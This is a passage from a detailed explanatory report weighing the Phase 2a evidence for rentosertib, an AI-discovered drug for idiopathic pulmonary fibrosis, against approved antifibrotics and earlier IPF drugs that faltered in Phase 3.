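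As a rough example, suppose the 98.4 mL gain describes only the 12 patients who finished, and the six who left did only as well as the average placebo patient. The average gain for all 18 would then be about 59 mL, and the gap with placebo would shrink from 119 to 79 mL.

### With and without background therapy

Patients who took neither nintedanib nor pirfenidone seem to have done best. Buntz reports that FVC rose by an average of 187.8 mL in this subgroup on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day. Insilico writes that FVC rose on average with 60 mg of rentosertib and fell with placebo, whether or not patients took one of the older drugs.

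Lung function may have changed in the same direction with and without an older drug, but probably by very different amounts. If half of the 60 mg group took an older drug, as in the trial as a whole, those patients must have gained only about 9 mL on average for the whole group to average 98.4 mL. If two-thirds took one, they would have gained about 54 mL. In both cases, most of the group's average gain came from patients taking rentosertib alone or nearly alone.

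This could matter a lot in practice because many future patients will already be taking another antifibrotic, but the subgroups are too small to support any conclusion. If patients in the 60 mg group varied as much as the published interval implies, the average for nine of them would be uncertain by about 135 mL in either direction. As in FIBRONEER-IPF, patients on an older drug may also have had more advanced disease. Insilico says that the subgroups need testing in larger trials.

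### Cough, walking and gas transfer

Patients rated their cough on the Leicester Cough Questionnaire, which measures how coughing affects daily life on a scale from 3 to 21, where higher is better. Fierce Biotech reports that by week 12 the group on 60 mg once a day had improved by two points compared with placebo, while the other two doses made no meaningful difference. Researchers usually treat a change of about 1.3 points as large enough for people with a chronic cough to notice, so a two-point improvement would be worthwhile if it is real.

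Cough and FVC improved in the same group, which is encouraging because patients can notice when they cough less. But both results could be due to chance. If several patients in that group happened to be going through a good spell, they would probably have coughed less and blown out more air.

The evidence on quality of life is weaker than the summary from PUMCH, the lead hospital, suggests. PUMCH reports a significant improvement in cough and a two-point improvement in quality-of-life scores, but the second result is probably the cough questionnaire again, which measures how cough affects people's lives and also improved by two points. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" because results varied so much between groups, although cough improved on 60 mg.

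Neither Insilico's announcements nor the hospital's summary reports an improvement in six-minute walk distance or diffusing capacity, and the trial's registry entry lists neither as a secondary endpoint. The evidence that rentosertib improves lung function therefore comes from FVC. Diffusing capacity would have been a useful check because it depends less on practice and effort than FVC does.

### Side effects

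Most patients in every group had at least one adverse event. AJMC gives the percentages for any event and the number of patients with a serious one:

| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Insilico concluded that the trial met its primary endpoint because the percentages in the third column were similar. Comparing these percentages is a weak test of safety because a patient with a mild headache counts the same as one with liver injury.

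The serious events are more worrying. They affected 39% of patients on 60 mg once a day and 18% on placebo. With so few people, this difference could also be due to chance. If the drug had no effect on serious events, chance alone would put seven or more of the ten affected patients in these two groups on the drug about 15% of the time. Still, the dose with the best FVC result also had the most serious events.

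In its June 2025 announcement, Insilico Medicine called serious adverse events "rare", but 16 of 71 patients had one. Buntz quotes a narrower claim from the trial paper, that serious events related to treatment were uncommon and about equally frequent in all groups. That could be true even with 16 patients affected, because people with IPF often become seriously ill for other reasons. But doctors have to judge whether a drug caused an event, and they can easily be wrong about a drug that few people have taken. The comparison of all serious events between randomised groups does not depend on their judgement.

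It is also unclear how ill these patients were. Insilico equates serious events with those of grade 3 or higher on a standard severity scale, and describes them as life-threatening or requiring a hospital stay. But a large rise in a liver enzyme can reach grade 3 on that scale in a person who feels well.

The most common adverse events were low potassium, abnormal liver function, diarrhoea and raised alanine aminotransferase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. Fierce Biotech reports that diarrhoea and abnormal liver function related to the drug each occurred in 14.8% of cases, which matches 8 of the 54 patients on rentosertib. Diarrhoea can lower potassium, and very low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

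Liver problems and diarrhoea were also the main reasons patients stopped treatment. Buntz reports that seven patients stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and that four of them were also taking nintedanib. Since nintedanib can raise liver enzymes, the combination may harm the liver more than either drug alone. Four cases are too few to establish that, but they are a good reason to check liver function often in anyone who takes both.

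Insilico and the hospital reported that all adverse events resolved after patients stopped taking the drug. This is reassuring about the risk of lasting harm from 12 weeks of treatment, but patients who have to stop the drug to recover can no longer benefit from it.

The trial could also easily have missed less common side effects. If 60 mg once a day caused a particular problem in one patient in 20, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 18 patients had it. The trial would also have missed problems that take longer than three months to develop, and people with IPF would probably take the drug for years.

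### How the investigators and others read the results

The investigators were fairly cautious in the journal. Buntz quotes the limitations they listed, which included the small groups, the short follow-up and the similar race of the patients, who all lived in China. They still found the results encouraging and concluded, reasonably, that longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients are "warranted", as quoted by AJMC.

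They have sometimes gone further in company announcements. In the November 2024 release that Fierce Biotech reported, the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said the FVC result suggested that the drug might "stop or even reverse" the disease. By June 2025, Xu was stressing that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) quoted another lung specialist, Chang Chen, who is helping to lead the Phase 3 trial and again spoke of the drug's potential to reverse IPF. A rise in FVC does not show that scars have shrunk, since FVC can also rise when inflammation eases.

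In a supporting analysis with Insilico, Qureight (2025), a British company that uses deep learning to measure disease on CT scans, found no statistically significant difference in disease severity between the trial's groups at the start. A group that starts with milder disease might do better regardless of treatment. Qureight also compared the patients with its own data on people with IPF and concluded that they were representative of patients worldwide.

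Neither finding supports the FVC result as strongly as Qureight suggests. With about 18 patients in each group, a statistical test would miss even a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Groups with equally severe disease at the start can also include different numbers of patients who decline quickly.

Qureight says that the similarity to other patients suggests the positive results "will be replicated" in larger populations. This does not follow, because the similarity is not evidence that rentosertib works. It is only a reason to expect that, if the drug works, it will work in other patients too. Qureight made these claims in a sponsored article about a project with Insilico, so they are not an independent assessment.

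There has been less independent comment. Buntz pointed to the liver problems and the low completion rate on the highest dose. In their review of IPF drugs in development, Novara and colleagues describe the trial mainly as evidence of safety and tolerability. They also warn that short-term surrogate endpoints may not reliably show whether an IPF drug changes the course of the disease. This warning is about the field in general, but it clearly applies to a 12-week change in FVC.

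### The American trial

Insilico began a second Phase 2a trial in the United States in February 2024. It could have shown whether the Chinese result would hold up in a different population and at different hospitals. The original plan, in the registry entry *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2023), was to enrol 60 patients for 12 weeks of treatment. INS018_055 is an earlier name for rentosertib.

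Insilico later made the trial smaller and simpler. A newer version of the entry, also copied by Syfrah (2023), gives a target of 40 patients at 12 sites, with one group taking rentosertib once a day and the other taking placebo. Novara and colleagues still describe the earlier plan for 60 patients and several doses. The trial's stated purpose is to demonstrate safety. It was still recruiting in November 2025, 21 months after it began, although Insilico planned to finish by the end of February 2026.

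It is unclear whether the trial reached its target. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, a page that monitors whether trials publish their results on time, still listed it as ongoing, with no results, in late March 2026. The legal deadline for reporting results is 28 February 2027.

Insilico's interim report of August 2026 gives no results from the American trial either. According to a footnote, the company placed its FDA application for oral rentosertib on inactive status "due to changes in our R&D strategies". The application is for permission to test the drug on people in the United States, and Insilico cannot give the pill to trial patients there while it is inactive. The footnote does not mention a safety problem. The company's Phase 3 trial is in China, so it may have chosen to concentrate its money and staff there.

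Even a complete American trial would have left much of the uncertainty about FVC. With 20 patients in each group and the same variation between patients as in China, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would have been about 115 mL either way. The trial could have revealed more about the liver, because any further cases of liver problems would have helped show whether the drug was responsible. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* also mentions a larger American study, combining Phases 2b and 3. Insilico would have to reactivate its application before it could start one.

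## Does rentosertib look better than the approved drugs?

Rentosertib's results look better than those of the approved drugs, but much of the difference comes from the length of the trials. Patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day gained FVC over 12 weeks, while patients on the approved drugs lost some in trials that lasted a year. Over 12 weeks, patients on nintedanib or nerandomilast also held steady, and rentosertib's result is so uncertain that its true effect could be smaller than theirs. No trial has compared it directly with an approved drug.

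### The case for yes

Patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day gained an average of 98 mL in 12 weeks. In the main year-long trials of the approved drugs, patients on a full dose lost an average of 114 to 235 mL. Rentosertib's 119 mL advantage over placebo after 12 weeks is also about as large as other drugs' advantages after 52 weeks, such as the 111.8 mL that McCrear gives for inhaled treprostinil in its two trials combined.

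Some accounts overstate rentosertib's benefit. *ERS Congress 2025*, a summary of a European lung conference, gives a gain of 188 mL on rentosertib and a loss of 20 mL on placebo. But the 188 mL comes only from patients on 60 mg who took neither nintedanib nor pirfenidone, while the 20 mL comes from the whole placebo group. Comparing the two figures gives an advantage of 208 mL, nearly twice the real figure.

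Patients on another experimental drug, buloxibutid, also had an average gain. The same summary reports that they gained 23 mL over 36 weeks in a Phase 2a trial, while controls lost 114 mL.

### The results in one table

Shorter trials of the approved drugs make a fairer comparison with rentosertib. INMARK compared nintedanib with placebo for 12 weeks, after which the placebo patients switched to nintedanib. Nerandomilast's Phase 2 trial, published in 2022, also lasted 12 weeks. *Deupirfenidone compared with pirfenidone and placebo in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (ELEVATE-IPF)* (Maher, Hamblin and colleagues, 2026) compared a modified form of pirfenidone with pirfenidone itself and placebo over 26 weeks.

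Negative numbers in the table are losses of FVC. The interval for rentosertib is an estimate from the published figures for each group, and the Phase 2 results for nerandomilast are medians.

| Drug and trial | Patients | Weeks | On background therapy | Change on drug (mL) | Change on placebo (mL) | Difference in mL (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib 60 mg once a day, GENESIS-IPF | 35 of 71 | 12 | About half | +98 | −20 | 119 (−6 to 243) |
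| Nintedanib, INMARK | 346 | 12 | None | +6 | −70 | 76 (32 to 120) |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg, Phase 2 | 73 of 147 | 12 | None | +6 | −82 | 88 (30 to 154) |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg, Phase 2 | 74 of 147 | 12 | All | +3 | −59 | 62 (6 to 126) |
| Pirfenidone, ELEVATE-IPF | 128 of 257 | 26 | None | −52 | −113 | 61 (−18 to 140) |
| Pirfenidone, ASCEND | 555 | 52 | None | −235 | −428 | 193 |
| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-1 | 1,066 in both INPULSIS trials | 52 | None | −115 | −240 | 125 (78 to 173) |
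| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-2 | 1,066 in both INPULSIS trials | 52 | None | −114 | −207 | 94 (45 to 143) |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg, FIBRONEER-IPF | 1,177, including the 9 mg group | 52 | 78% | −115 | −184 | 69 (30 to 107) |

If the rows were ranked by difference from placebo, pirfenidone would come both first, with 193 mL in ASCEND, and last, with 61 mL at the same dose in ELEVATE-IPF. But ASCEND ran for twice as long and probably counted patients who died as having an FVC of zero, while Maher and colleagues applied no penalty for death in ELEVATE-IPF. Rentosertib's place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the approved drugs.

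The choice of patients also matters. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* covers the 196 Americans in FIBRONEER-IPF. Those on placebo lost 258 mL in a year, and the 18 mg dose reduced the loss by 132 mL (95% confidence interval 34 to 230), almost twice the effect in the whole trial. The subgroup was small, so chance may explain much of that difference. The American figure for nerandomilast is higher than the Chinese figure for rentosertib, but this doesn't show that nerandomilast is the better drug.

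The patients also differed in how ill they were at the start. *Home spirometry in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* gives an average FVC of 97.5% of the predicted value in INMARK, which is close to normal. The average in ELEVATE-IPF was 79%, and the rentosertib trial admitted people with values as low as 40%.

Comparing the 12-week rows removes one of these problems but weakens the case for rentosertib. Patients on nintedanib and nerandomilast also gained 3 to 6 mL in 12 weeks, so the absence of a loss over that time is not unique to rentosertib. Rentosertib's 98 mL gain is still much larger, but the lower end of its interval, 11 mL, is close to the gains on the other drugs.

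### Why 12 weeks cannot stand in for a year

It is tempting to convert the rentosertib result into a yearly rate so that it can sit beside the others:

98.4 mL × 52/12 ≈ 426 mL a year

No one expects scarred lungs to gain 426 mL of FVC a year. The average patient in ELEVATE-IPF had an FVC of 2.64 litres, about 0.7 litres below the value predicted for a healthy person. At that rate of gain, the patient would reach the predicted value in about 20 months and then exceed it.

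The same calculation would have been badly wrong for patients in INMARK. It turns a gain of 6 mL in 12 weeks into a gain of 26 mL in a year, but patients who took nintedanib for all 52 weeks lost FVC at a rate of about 89 mL a year in clinic tests.

A drug could also raise FVC once and then only slow its decline. If the 98 mL gain is real and patients then lose FVC as fast as those on nintedanib did in INPULSIS, they would lose about 88 mL over the remaining 40 weeks and finish the year 10 mL above their starting point. If they declined as fast as the untreated patients in INPULSIS, they would finish about 74 mL below their starting point. Either result would be good for a person with IPF, but both are far below a gain of 426 mL.

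### What could raise FVC in 12 weeks?

Chance is the simplest explanation. Individual patients often have a higher FVC after three months than at the start. *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF* (McCrear, 2026) describes early data from RENEW, a Phase 2 trial of another experimental drug. After 12 weeks, 8 of 24 patients had gained FVC, 11 had lost up to 5.7% and 5 had lost more. The trial is still blinded, so the eight may include people on placebo. In a group of 18, a few more gains than usual would noticeably raise the average. Only a larger trial can rule this out.

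Errors in the breathing test add to the problem, as shown by the two patients in the rentosertib trial who had conflicting readings before treatment. ELEVATE-IPF had better protection against such errors. Specialists reviewed the tests centrally and used only those with one of the top two quality grades, which more than 88% of tests in every group achieved. Patients blew into the spirometer at the start and at weeks 4, 8, 16 and 26. The researchers estimated each group's trend from all the visits, so one bad reading distorts the result less than it would in a comparison of only the first and last tests.

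If the effect on the lungs is real, it could come from reduced inflammation. Swollen tissue is stiff, so a drug that reduced the swelling could raise FVC within weeks without removing any scar. The rise in IL-10, a protein that calms inflammation, fits this explanation. If it is right, FVC should rise early and then level off or fall again, and CT scans should show less cloudiness but the same amount of scarring.

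The timing of an effect is therefore a clue to its cause. *Preferential phosphodiesterase inhibition as a novel strategy to modulate key pathways* reports that average FVC in the nerandomilast and placebo groups began to differ by week 2, and that the gap kept growing up to week 76. Two weeks is too short for much scar tissue to form or disappear, so something faster probably caused the early gap. But we would expect a drug that slows the disease to produce a gap that grows for more than a year. The rentosertib trial treated patients for only 12 weeks, so it could not distinguish a brief improvement from a lasting one.

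True repair is the most hopeful explanation and needs the most evidence. The body would have to remove collagen and rebuild the thin lining of the air sacs. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that Wnt signalling supports the repair of that lining. Since TNIK helps pass on Wnt signals, blocking TNIK could in principle both reduce scarring and hinder regrowth of the lining.

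Laboratory signs of reversal are not enough to show that a drug will reverse IPF in patients. Nerandomilast can turn myofibroblasts from IPF lungs back into a less active form in a dish, yet patients who take it still lose FVC over a year.

Changes in blood proteins cannot show whether rentosertib is better than the approved drugs, because nintedanib changes them too. *Effects of nintedanib on circulating biomarkers of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that in the INMARK trial the drug seemed to affect two markers of damage to the lung lining, CA-125 and SP-D, in as little as four weeks. In a statistical analysis, the change in CA-125 accounted for about 40% of nintedanib's effect on FVC over 12 weeks. Those patients' lungs still got worse over the year. A drug that only slows the disease could therefore produce a fall in harmful proteins alongside a better FVC.

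Scans would be more convincing. McCrear mentions a CT analysis that checked for larger lung volumes after treatment with taladegib, another drug in development. However, the researchers planned that analysis only after the trial, and lung volume on a scan also depends on how deeply the patient breathes in. The case for repair would be stronger if CT scans showed less scar tissue, the tracer scan used for bexotegrast showed a lower collagen signal, and diffusing capacity improved. If the improvement also lasted for months after patients stopped the drug, reduced inflammation would be a much less likely explanation.

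### Is rentosertib better than placebo?

Saying that rentosertib works could mean that it is better than placebo, that it is better than an approved drug, or that it helps patients who already take an approved drug. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, but even that is unproven because the estimated interval for the difference between rentosertib and placebo includes zero.

In a trial this small, such an interval is only weak evidence against a drug. In ELEVATE-IPF, pirfenidone's advantage over placebo could also have been due to chance (p = 0.13), even though the pirfenidone group was more than three times as large as the 60 mg rentosertib group. Few doctors would take this as a sign that pirfenidone does not work, because it had already succeeded in ASCEND, whereas rentosertib has no earlier trial showing that it works.

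### Is it better than an approved drug?

The available data cannot answer this. One can make a rough indirect comparison by subtracting nintedanib's 12-week advantage over placebo in INMARK from rentosertib's:

118.7 − 76.1 ≈ 43 mL in favour of rentosertib

The standard errors are about 61 mL for rentosertib and 23 mL for nintedanib, which combine to give about 65 mL for the difference between the drugs. The 95% interval for that difference therefore runs from about 85 mL in nintedanib's favour to about 170 mL in rentosertib's. This range is too narrow, because the calculation wrongly assumes that the two trials enrolled similar patients.

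A better drug should also be one that patients can keep taking. Only 67% of patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day completed 12 weeks. In ELEVATE-IPF, 68% of patients on pirfenidone were still taking it after 26 weeks. The groups are too small and too different for a firm comparison, but these figures don't suggest that rentosertib at this dose is easier to tolerate than pirfenidone.

Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to one drug or the other can show which is better. Maher and colleagues point out that companies have kept testing new IPF drugs against placebo since 2014, so doctors have had no direct comparison of how well antifibrotics work. ELEVATE-IPF came close to providing one. It tested deupirfenidone, which is pirfenidone with three hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. This changes how the body processes the drug and may let patients tolerate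 a higher dose.

The trial randomly assigned 257 patients in 14 countries to four groups, none of which took background therapy:

| Treatment, three times a day | Patients | Change in FVC over 26 weeks (mL) | 95% confidence interval | Still on treatment at week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 65 | −113 | −167 to −58 | 80% |
| Pirfenidone 801 mg | 63 | −52 | −109 to 6 | 68% |
| Deupirfenidone 550 mg | 65 | −81 | −138 to −23 | 65% |
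| Deupirfenidone 825 mg | 64 | −22 | −78 to 35 | 78% |

The higher dose of deupirfenidone beat placebo by 91 mL (12 to 170), while pirfenidone's advantage of 61 mL was not statistically significant. The difference between the two drugs was 30 mL. The published intervals imply a range of roughly −50 to 111 mL for that difference, so pirfenidone could still be the better drug. Maher and colleagues call the difference "extremely encouraging", but say the trial was too small to show superiority. Five patients on pirfenidone died, and their missing tests may have affected its result.

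Pirfenidone reduced the loss of FVC by 54% compared with placebo, much as in ASCEND, which suggests that the trial could detect a working drug. The rentosertib trial had no pirfenidone group. If it had included one, and patients taking pirfenidone had also gained 100 mL of FVC, readers would have suspected the measurements.

Celea Therapeutics, which is now developing deupirfenidone, has begun a larger trial to test whether it is better than pirfenidone. Indian Pharma Post's *Celea Therapeutics lands $180 million* (2026) describes the trial, SURPASS-IPF, as the first Phase 3 trial in IPF to compare two drugs head to head. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety of LYT-100 (Deupirfenidone)*, about 1,100 patients will take either 825 mg of deupirfenidone or 801 mg of pirfenidone three times a day for at least 52 weeks, without knowing which. They may not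 take any other antifibrotic during the trial, and they must never have taken pirfenidone, so the trial will not favour people who already know they tolerate it.

SURPASS-IPF has no placebo group, so all patients receive an active drug, but the differences between groups are likely to be smaller than in a placebo-controlled trial and harder to detect. If patients vary as much as they did in ELEVATE-IPF, having 550 patients in each group would reduce the margin of error from about 80 mL to about 27 mL. Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial* (2026) reports that treatment began in July 2026 and that Celea expects results in the second half of 2029.

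Insilico could run a similar trial of rentosertib against nintedanib or nerandomilast. With the same variation between patients, about 85 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 100 mL. Detecting an advantage of 30 mL with the same probability would take more than 900 in each group.

In patients whose lung scarring had progressed despite treatment, switching to pamufetinib, a new drug that blocks several kinases, was no better than staying on a standard antifibrotic (HCPLive, 2026). About 12% of patients on each dose of pamufetinib stopped taking it, while nobody in the comparison group stopped treatment. The investigators attributed the results partly to the drug's effect on kinases it wasn't meant to target, including one that helps the lung lining repair itself. Rentosertib also blocks several kinases besides its target, TNIK, although not necessarily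 the same ones.

### Does it help patients who already take one?

This claim has the least support. Most of the average gain on 60 mg came from patients who took no older drug. Saintsing writes in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib provided no additional benefit when combined with nintedanib or pirfenidone. However, the subgroups were too small to establish or rule out such a benefit.

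Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist outside the project whom Saintsing interviewed, said that before starting a larger trial he would "want to explain why they're not seeing additivity". The patients on older drugs may have been sicker, or the result may be due to chance. The drugs may also act on some of the same signals, so adding the second has less effect. Or one drug may change the level of the other in the blood, as pirfenidone does with nerandomilast. Researchers could check for this fairly quickly by measuring rentosertib levels in patients on each combination.

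Side effects could also limit the benefit of combining drugs if patients cannot tolerate both, as the liver problems in patients who took rentosertib with nintedanib suggest. Maher and colleagues did not allow nintedanib in ELEVATE-IPF because small trials that combined it with pirfenidone had high rates of side effects and withdrawal.

In FIBRONEER-IPF, patients already on nintedanib who added nerandomilast lost less FVC over a year than those who added placebo, which is good evidence of an added benefit. A convincing result for rentosertib would need the same comparison, with enough patients on each older drug to analyse each group separately. Cruwys expects a drug that adds nothing to the older ones to struggle commercially, because nintedanib and pirfenidone are losing patent protection and will become cheaper.

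## How well have early results in this disease held up?

Most early results in IPF have not held up. Five drugs looked good in small trials over the past decade, but four of them failed in larger ones, and two of those four may have harmed patients. The fifth, nerandomilast, kept most of its advantage over placebo and won approval, but its patients held their FVC steady only for the first 12 weeks, not for a year. This record is a good reason to expect a smaller effect from rentosertib than its Phase 2a trial found, but it is too short to estimate the odds that the drug works.

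| Drug | Early trial: patients, weeks | Early difference from placebo (mL) | Larger trial: patients, weeks | Later difference from placebo (mL) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23, 12 | 95 | 1,306, 52 | 9 (−33 to 51) | Stopped early: no benefit, more deaths |
| Pamrevlumab | 103, 48 | 179 | 356, 48 | 70 (−60 to 190) | No significant benefit |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117, 28 | About 77 | 664, 52 | −21 | Stopped early: no benefit |
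| Bexotegrast, highest dose | About 50, 12 | About 140 | About 360, 52 planned | – | Stopped early: possible harm |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg | 147, 12 | 88 alone, 62 with an older drug | 1,177, 52 | 69 (30 to 107) | Approved |

Positive differences favour the drug, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

### Ziritaxestat

Ziritaxestat is a pill that blocks autotaxin, an enzyme that helps make lysophosphatidic acid (LPA), a fatty molecule that promotes scarring. *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and pharmacodynamics of GLPG1690, a novel autotaxin inhibitor* (2018) describes FLORA, the Belgian company Galapagos's first trial of the drug in patients. Seventeen patients took ziritaxestat and six took placebo for 12 weeks, and none took an older antifibrotic during the trial. On average, FVC rose by 25 mL on ziritaxestat (95% confidence interval −75 to 124) and fell by 70 mL on placebo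 (−208 to 68).

Combining those two intervals gives a range of roughly −75 to 265 mL for the difference, so the results were compatible with moderate harm, a very large benefit, or anything in between. Galapagos nevertheless said the drug had halted the decline in lung function, according to Fierce Biotech's *Galapagos to take IPF drug into late-stage trial after phase 2 win*.

Two year-long Phase 3 trials, ISABELA 1 and 2, then enrolled 1,306 patients. In *Ziritaxestat, a Novel Autotaxin Inhibitor, and Lung Function in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2023), Maher, Ford and colleagues report that patients on the FLORA dose lost 157 mL of FVC a year, compared with 166 mL on placebo. The confidence interval around that 9 mL difference excludes an effect close to 95 mL. Galapagos ended both trials in 2021, after a safety committee found no benefit and saw more deaths on the higher dose.

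Maher and colleagues do not know why the early result disappeared. They suggest that FLORA was too small and too short, and that few patients in it resembled those on standard treatment. The last explanation does not fit their data well, because ISABELA patients who took neither nintedanib nor pirfenidone did no better on ziritaxestat than on placebo (a difference of −6 mL, 95% confidence interval −77 to 65).

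Ziritaxestat failed even though it acted on its target. It cut LPA in the blood by up to about 90% in FLORA, and LPA also fell in more than 70% of the treated patients in ISABELA. This suggests that even good evidence that rentosertib blocks TNIK in patients' lungs, which nobody has yet, would not show whether the drug helps them.

### Pamrevlumab

Pamrevlumab had a much better early trial. The drug is an antibody, infused every three weeks, that blocks connective tissue growth factor, a protein involved in scarring. The Phase 2 trial, PRAISE, followed 103 patients for 48 weeks. The drug's developer, Kyntra Bio (then called FibroGen), reported an average loss of 129 mL on pamrevlumab and 308 mL on placebo. The difference was statistically significant, and CT scans also suggested less scarring with the drug.

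The Phase 3 trial, ZEPHYRUS-1, gave 356 patients the same dose for the same length of time. Raghu, Richeldi and colleagues, in *Pamrevlumab for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2024), report losses of 260 mL on the drug and 330 mL on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-three patients died in each group. The benefit on CT scans did not recur either, as the volume of scarred lung grew by 251 mL with pamrevlumab and 268 mL with placebo. FibroGen then ended a second Phase 3 trial already under way. Zuojun Xu, who later led the Chinese trial of rentosertib, was a co-author of the paper.

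The 70 mL difference is almost the same as nerandomilast's 69 mL in FIBRONEER-IPF, which was statistically significant mainly because that trial was more than three times as large. ZEPHYRUS-1 had too few patients to reliably detect an effect of that size. Its designers planned to detect a difference of 120 mL, which must have looked cautious after the 179 mL in PRAISE. So pamrevlumab may have a modest effect that the trial could not confirm, although there was no sign of one in the deaths, scans or symptom scores. An inflated early result can raise false hopes and also lead a company to run a trial that is too small.

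Raghu and colleagues offer other explanations. Patients in ZEPHYRUS-1 were sicker than those in PRAISE, and sicker patients might respond less. ZEPHYRUS-1 patients could also add nintedanib or pirfenidone if they got worse, but this is unlikely to have hidden a benefit, because slightly more patients added one in the pamrevlumab group (19%) than in the placebo group (15%).

### Zinpentraxin alfa

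Zinpentraxin alfa is a manufactured version of a blood protein that restrains scarring. In its Phase 2 trial, 117 patients received the drug or placebo for 28 weeks, and FVC fell by 2.5 percentage points of the predicted value on the drug and by 4.8 points on placebo. For an average-sized patient in ELEVATE-IPF, the 2.3-point difference would be about 77 mL.

The Phase 3 trial, STARSCAPE, randomised 664 patients. The sponsor stopped it early after a planned check showed no benefit. *Zinpentraxin alfa for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Richeldi, Raghu and colleagues, 2024) reports average one-year losses of 236 mL on the drug and 215 mL on placebo.

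The researchers then reanalysed the Phase 2 data and found that two placebo patients with extreme losses of FVC had produced the apparent benefit. Luca Richeldi, the lead author, said in Medicom's *STARSCAPE zinpentraxin alfa does not ameliorate health status in IPF* that researchers should be cautious with FVC data that contain outliers. Only about 39 patients received placebo in Phase 2, so if two of them each lost a litre more than the rest, they would lower the group's average by about 51 mL.

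The groups in the rentosertib trial were less than half that size. In a group of 18, one patient whose FVC changed by an extra litre would move the average by 56 mL. The outlying placebo patient in that trial seems to have made rentosertib look worse, so that patient does not explain the drug's good result. However, one or two large gains could account for much of the average in the 60 mg group. Plotting each patient's change would help show whether they do.

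### Bexotegrast

The closest precedent for rentosertib is bexotegrast, a pill that blocks two proteins that help activate TGF-β. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, tested four doses in small groups in the 12-week INTEGRIS-IPF trial, and the highest dose gave the best result. The roughly 20 patients on that dose gained an average of about 30 mL of FVC, while placebo patients lost about 111 mL. Unlike rentosertib, bexotegrast also had evidence from the collagen scan described earlier.

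Pliant then began BEACON-IPF, a year-long trial in about 360 patients. In early 2025 it stopped the trial on the advice of its safety committee, because patients on the drug were having more IPF-related adverse events than those on placebo. Earlier results had shown a gain in FVC, encouraging markers and an apparent dose response, but these did not predict the excess of adverse events.

### Nerandomilast

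Nerandomilast's Phase 2 trial lasted 12 weeks, like those of ziritaxestat, bexotegrast and rentosertib. FVC stayed steady in patients taking 18 mg twice a day, and Richeldi and colleagues wrote that the drug had prevented a decline.

Nerandomilast's advantage over placebo was about as large after a year in FIBRONEER-IPF (69 mL) as it had been at 12 weeks (62 and 88 mL). But the 12-week figures had seemed to show the drug preventing any decline. If that had continued, the advantage would have grown to about 184 mL, the amount the placebo group lost over the year. Patients on nerandomilast lost 115 mL, so the drug slowed the decline but did not stop it.

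The Phase 2 trial of nerandomilast was probably more trustworthy than the others for several reasons. It was larger than FLORA, and it tested a single dose, so nobody could pick out whichever of several dose groups had done best by chance. The investigators also randomised patients separately according to whether they took an older drug, and the two comparisons, in different patients, favoured nerandomilast by similar amounts. The rentosertib trial tested three doses, and most of the gain on the best one came from patients who took no older drug.

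### The winner's curse

Even if nobody makes a mistake, drugs that reach Phase 3 will tend to do worse there than in earlier trials, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Companies choose these drugs because their early results were good, and good early results are partly luck.

Suppose many companies each test a drug that truly prevents the loss of 50 mL of FVC, in trials about as imprecise as the rentosertib trial, where the standard error of the difference between the groups was about 60 mL. By chance, roughly one trial in five will show a difference of 100 mL or more. If only those drugs go on to Phase 3, their average result will be about 134 mL in Phase 2 but 50 mL in Phase 3. The average falls because the drugs were chosen from trials in which chance tended to exaggerate the benefit.

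About one in 20 drugs with no effect would also pass this test by showing a difference of at least 100 mL, and those that did would average about 125 mL. That is nearly as much as the drugs with a real effect, so a large difference in a small trial is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

Choosing the best of several doses adds to the problem. If all three doses of rentosertib worked equally well, the best group's result would still exceed the true effect by about 35 mL on average, because group averages vary by chance. The correction could be smaller, because 60 mg at once was the highest single dose and so the most likely to work best. But some correction is appropriate, and one of 35 mL would remove more than a quarter of the observed 119 mL difference.

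### Unusual placebo groups

A drug can also look good because the patients on placebo did badly. In INPULSIS, the placebo patients lost an average of 79 mL by week 12. If bexotegrast's placebo group had lost that much instead of 111 mL, the drug's advantage would have shrunk from about 140 to about 109 mL. The six placebo patients in FLORA lost an average of 70 mL, close to the INPULSIS figure, but the interval of −208 to 68 mL is too wide to show whether their decline was typical.

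This explanation does not fit rentosertib. The placebo group in its trial lost only 20 mL, less than expected, and a typical loss would have made the drug's advantage larger. If chance exaggerated the drug's benefit, it did so mainly through the results of the patients who took it.

The FVC lost by placebo groups in long trials also varies, from 166 mL a year in ISABELA to 330 mL over 48 weeks in ZEPHYRUS-1. Statistical methods explain part of this difference. In ZEPHYRUS-1, the placebo group's unadjusted average FVC fell by 108 mL, from 2,416 to 2,308 mL. The published 330 mL comes from a model that accounts for missing tests and counts deaths as poor outcomes.

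### Harms that take time to appear

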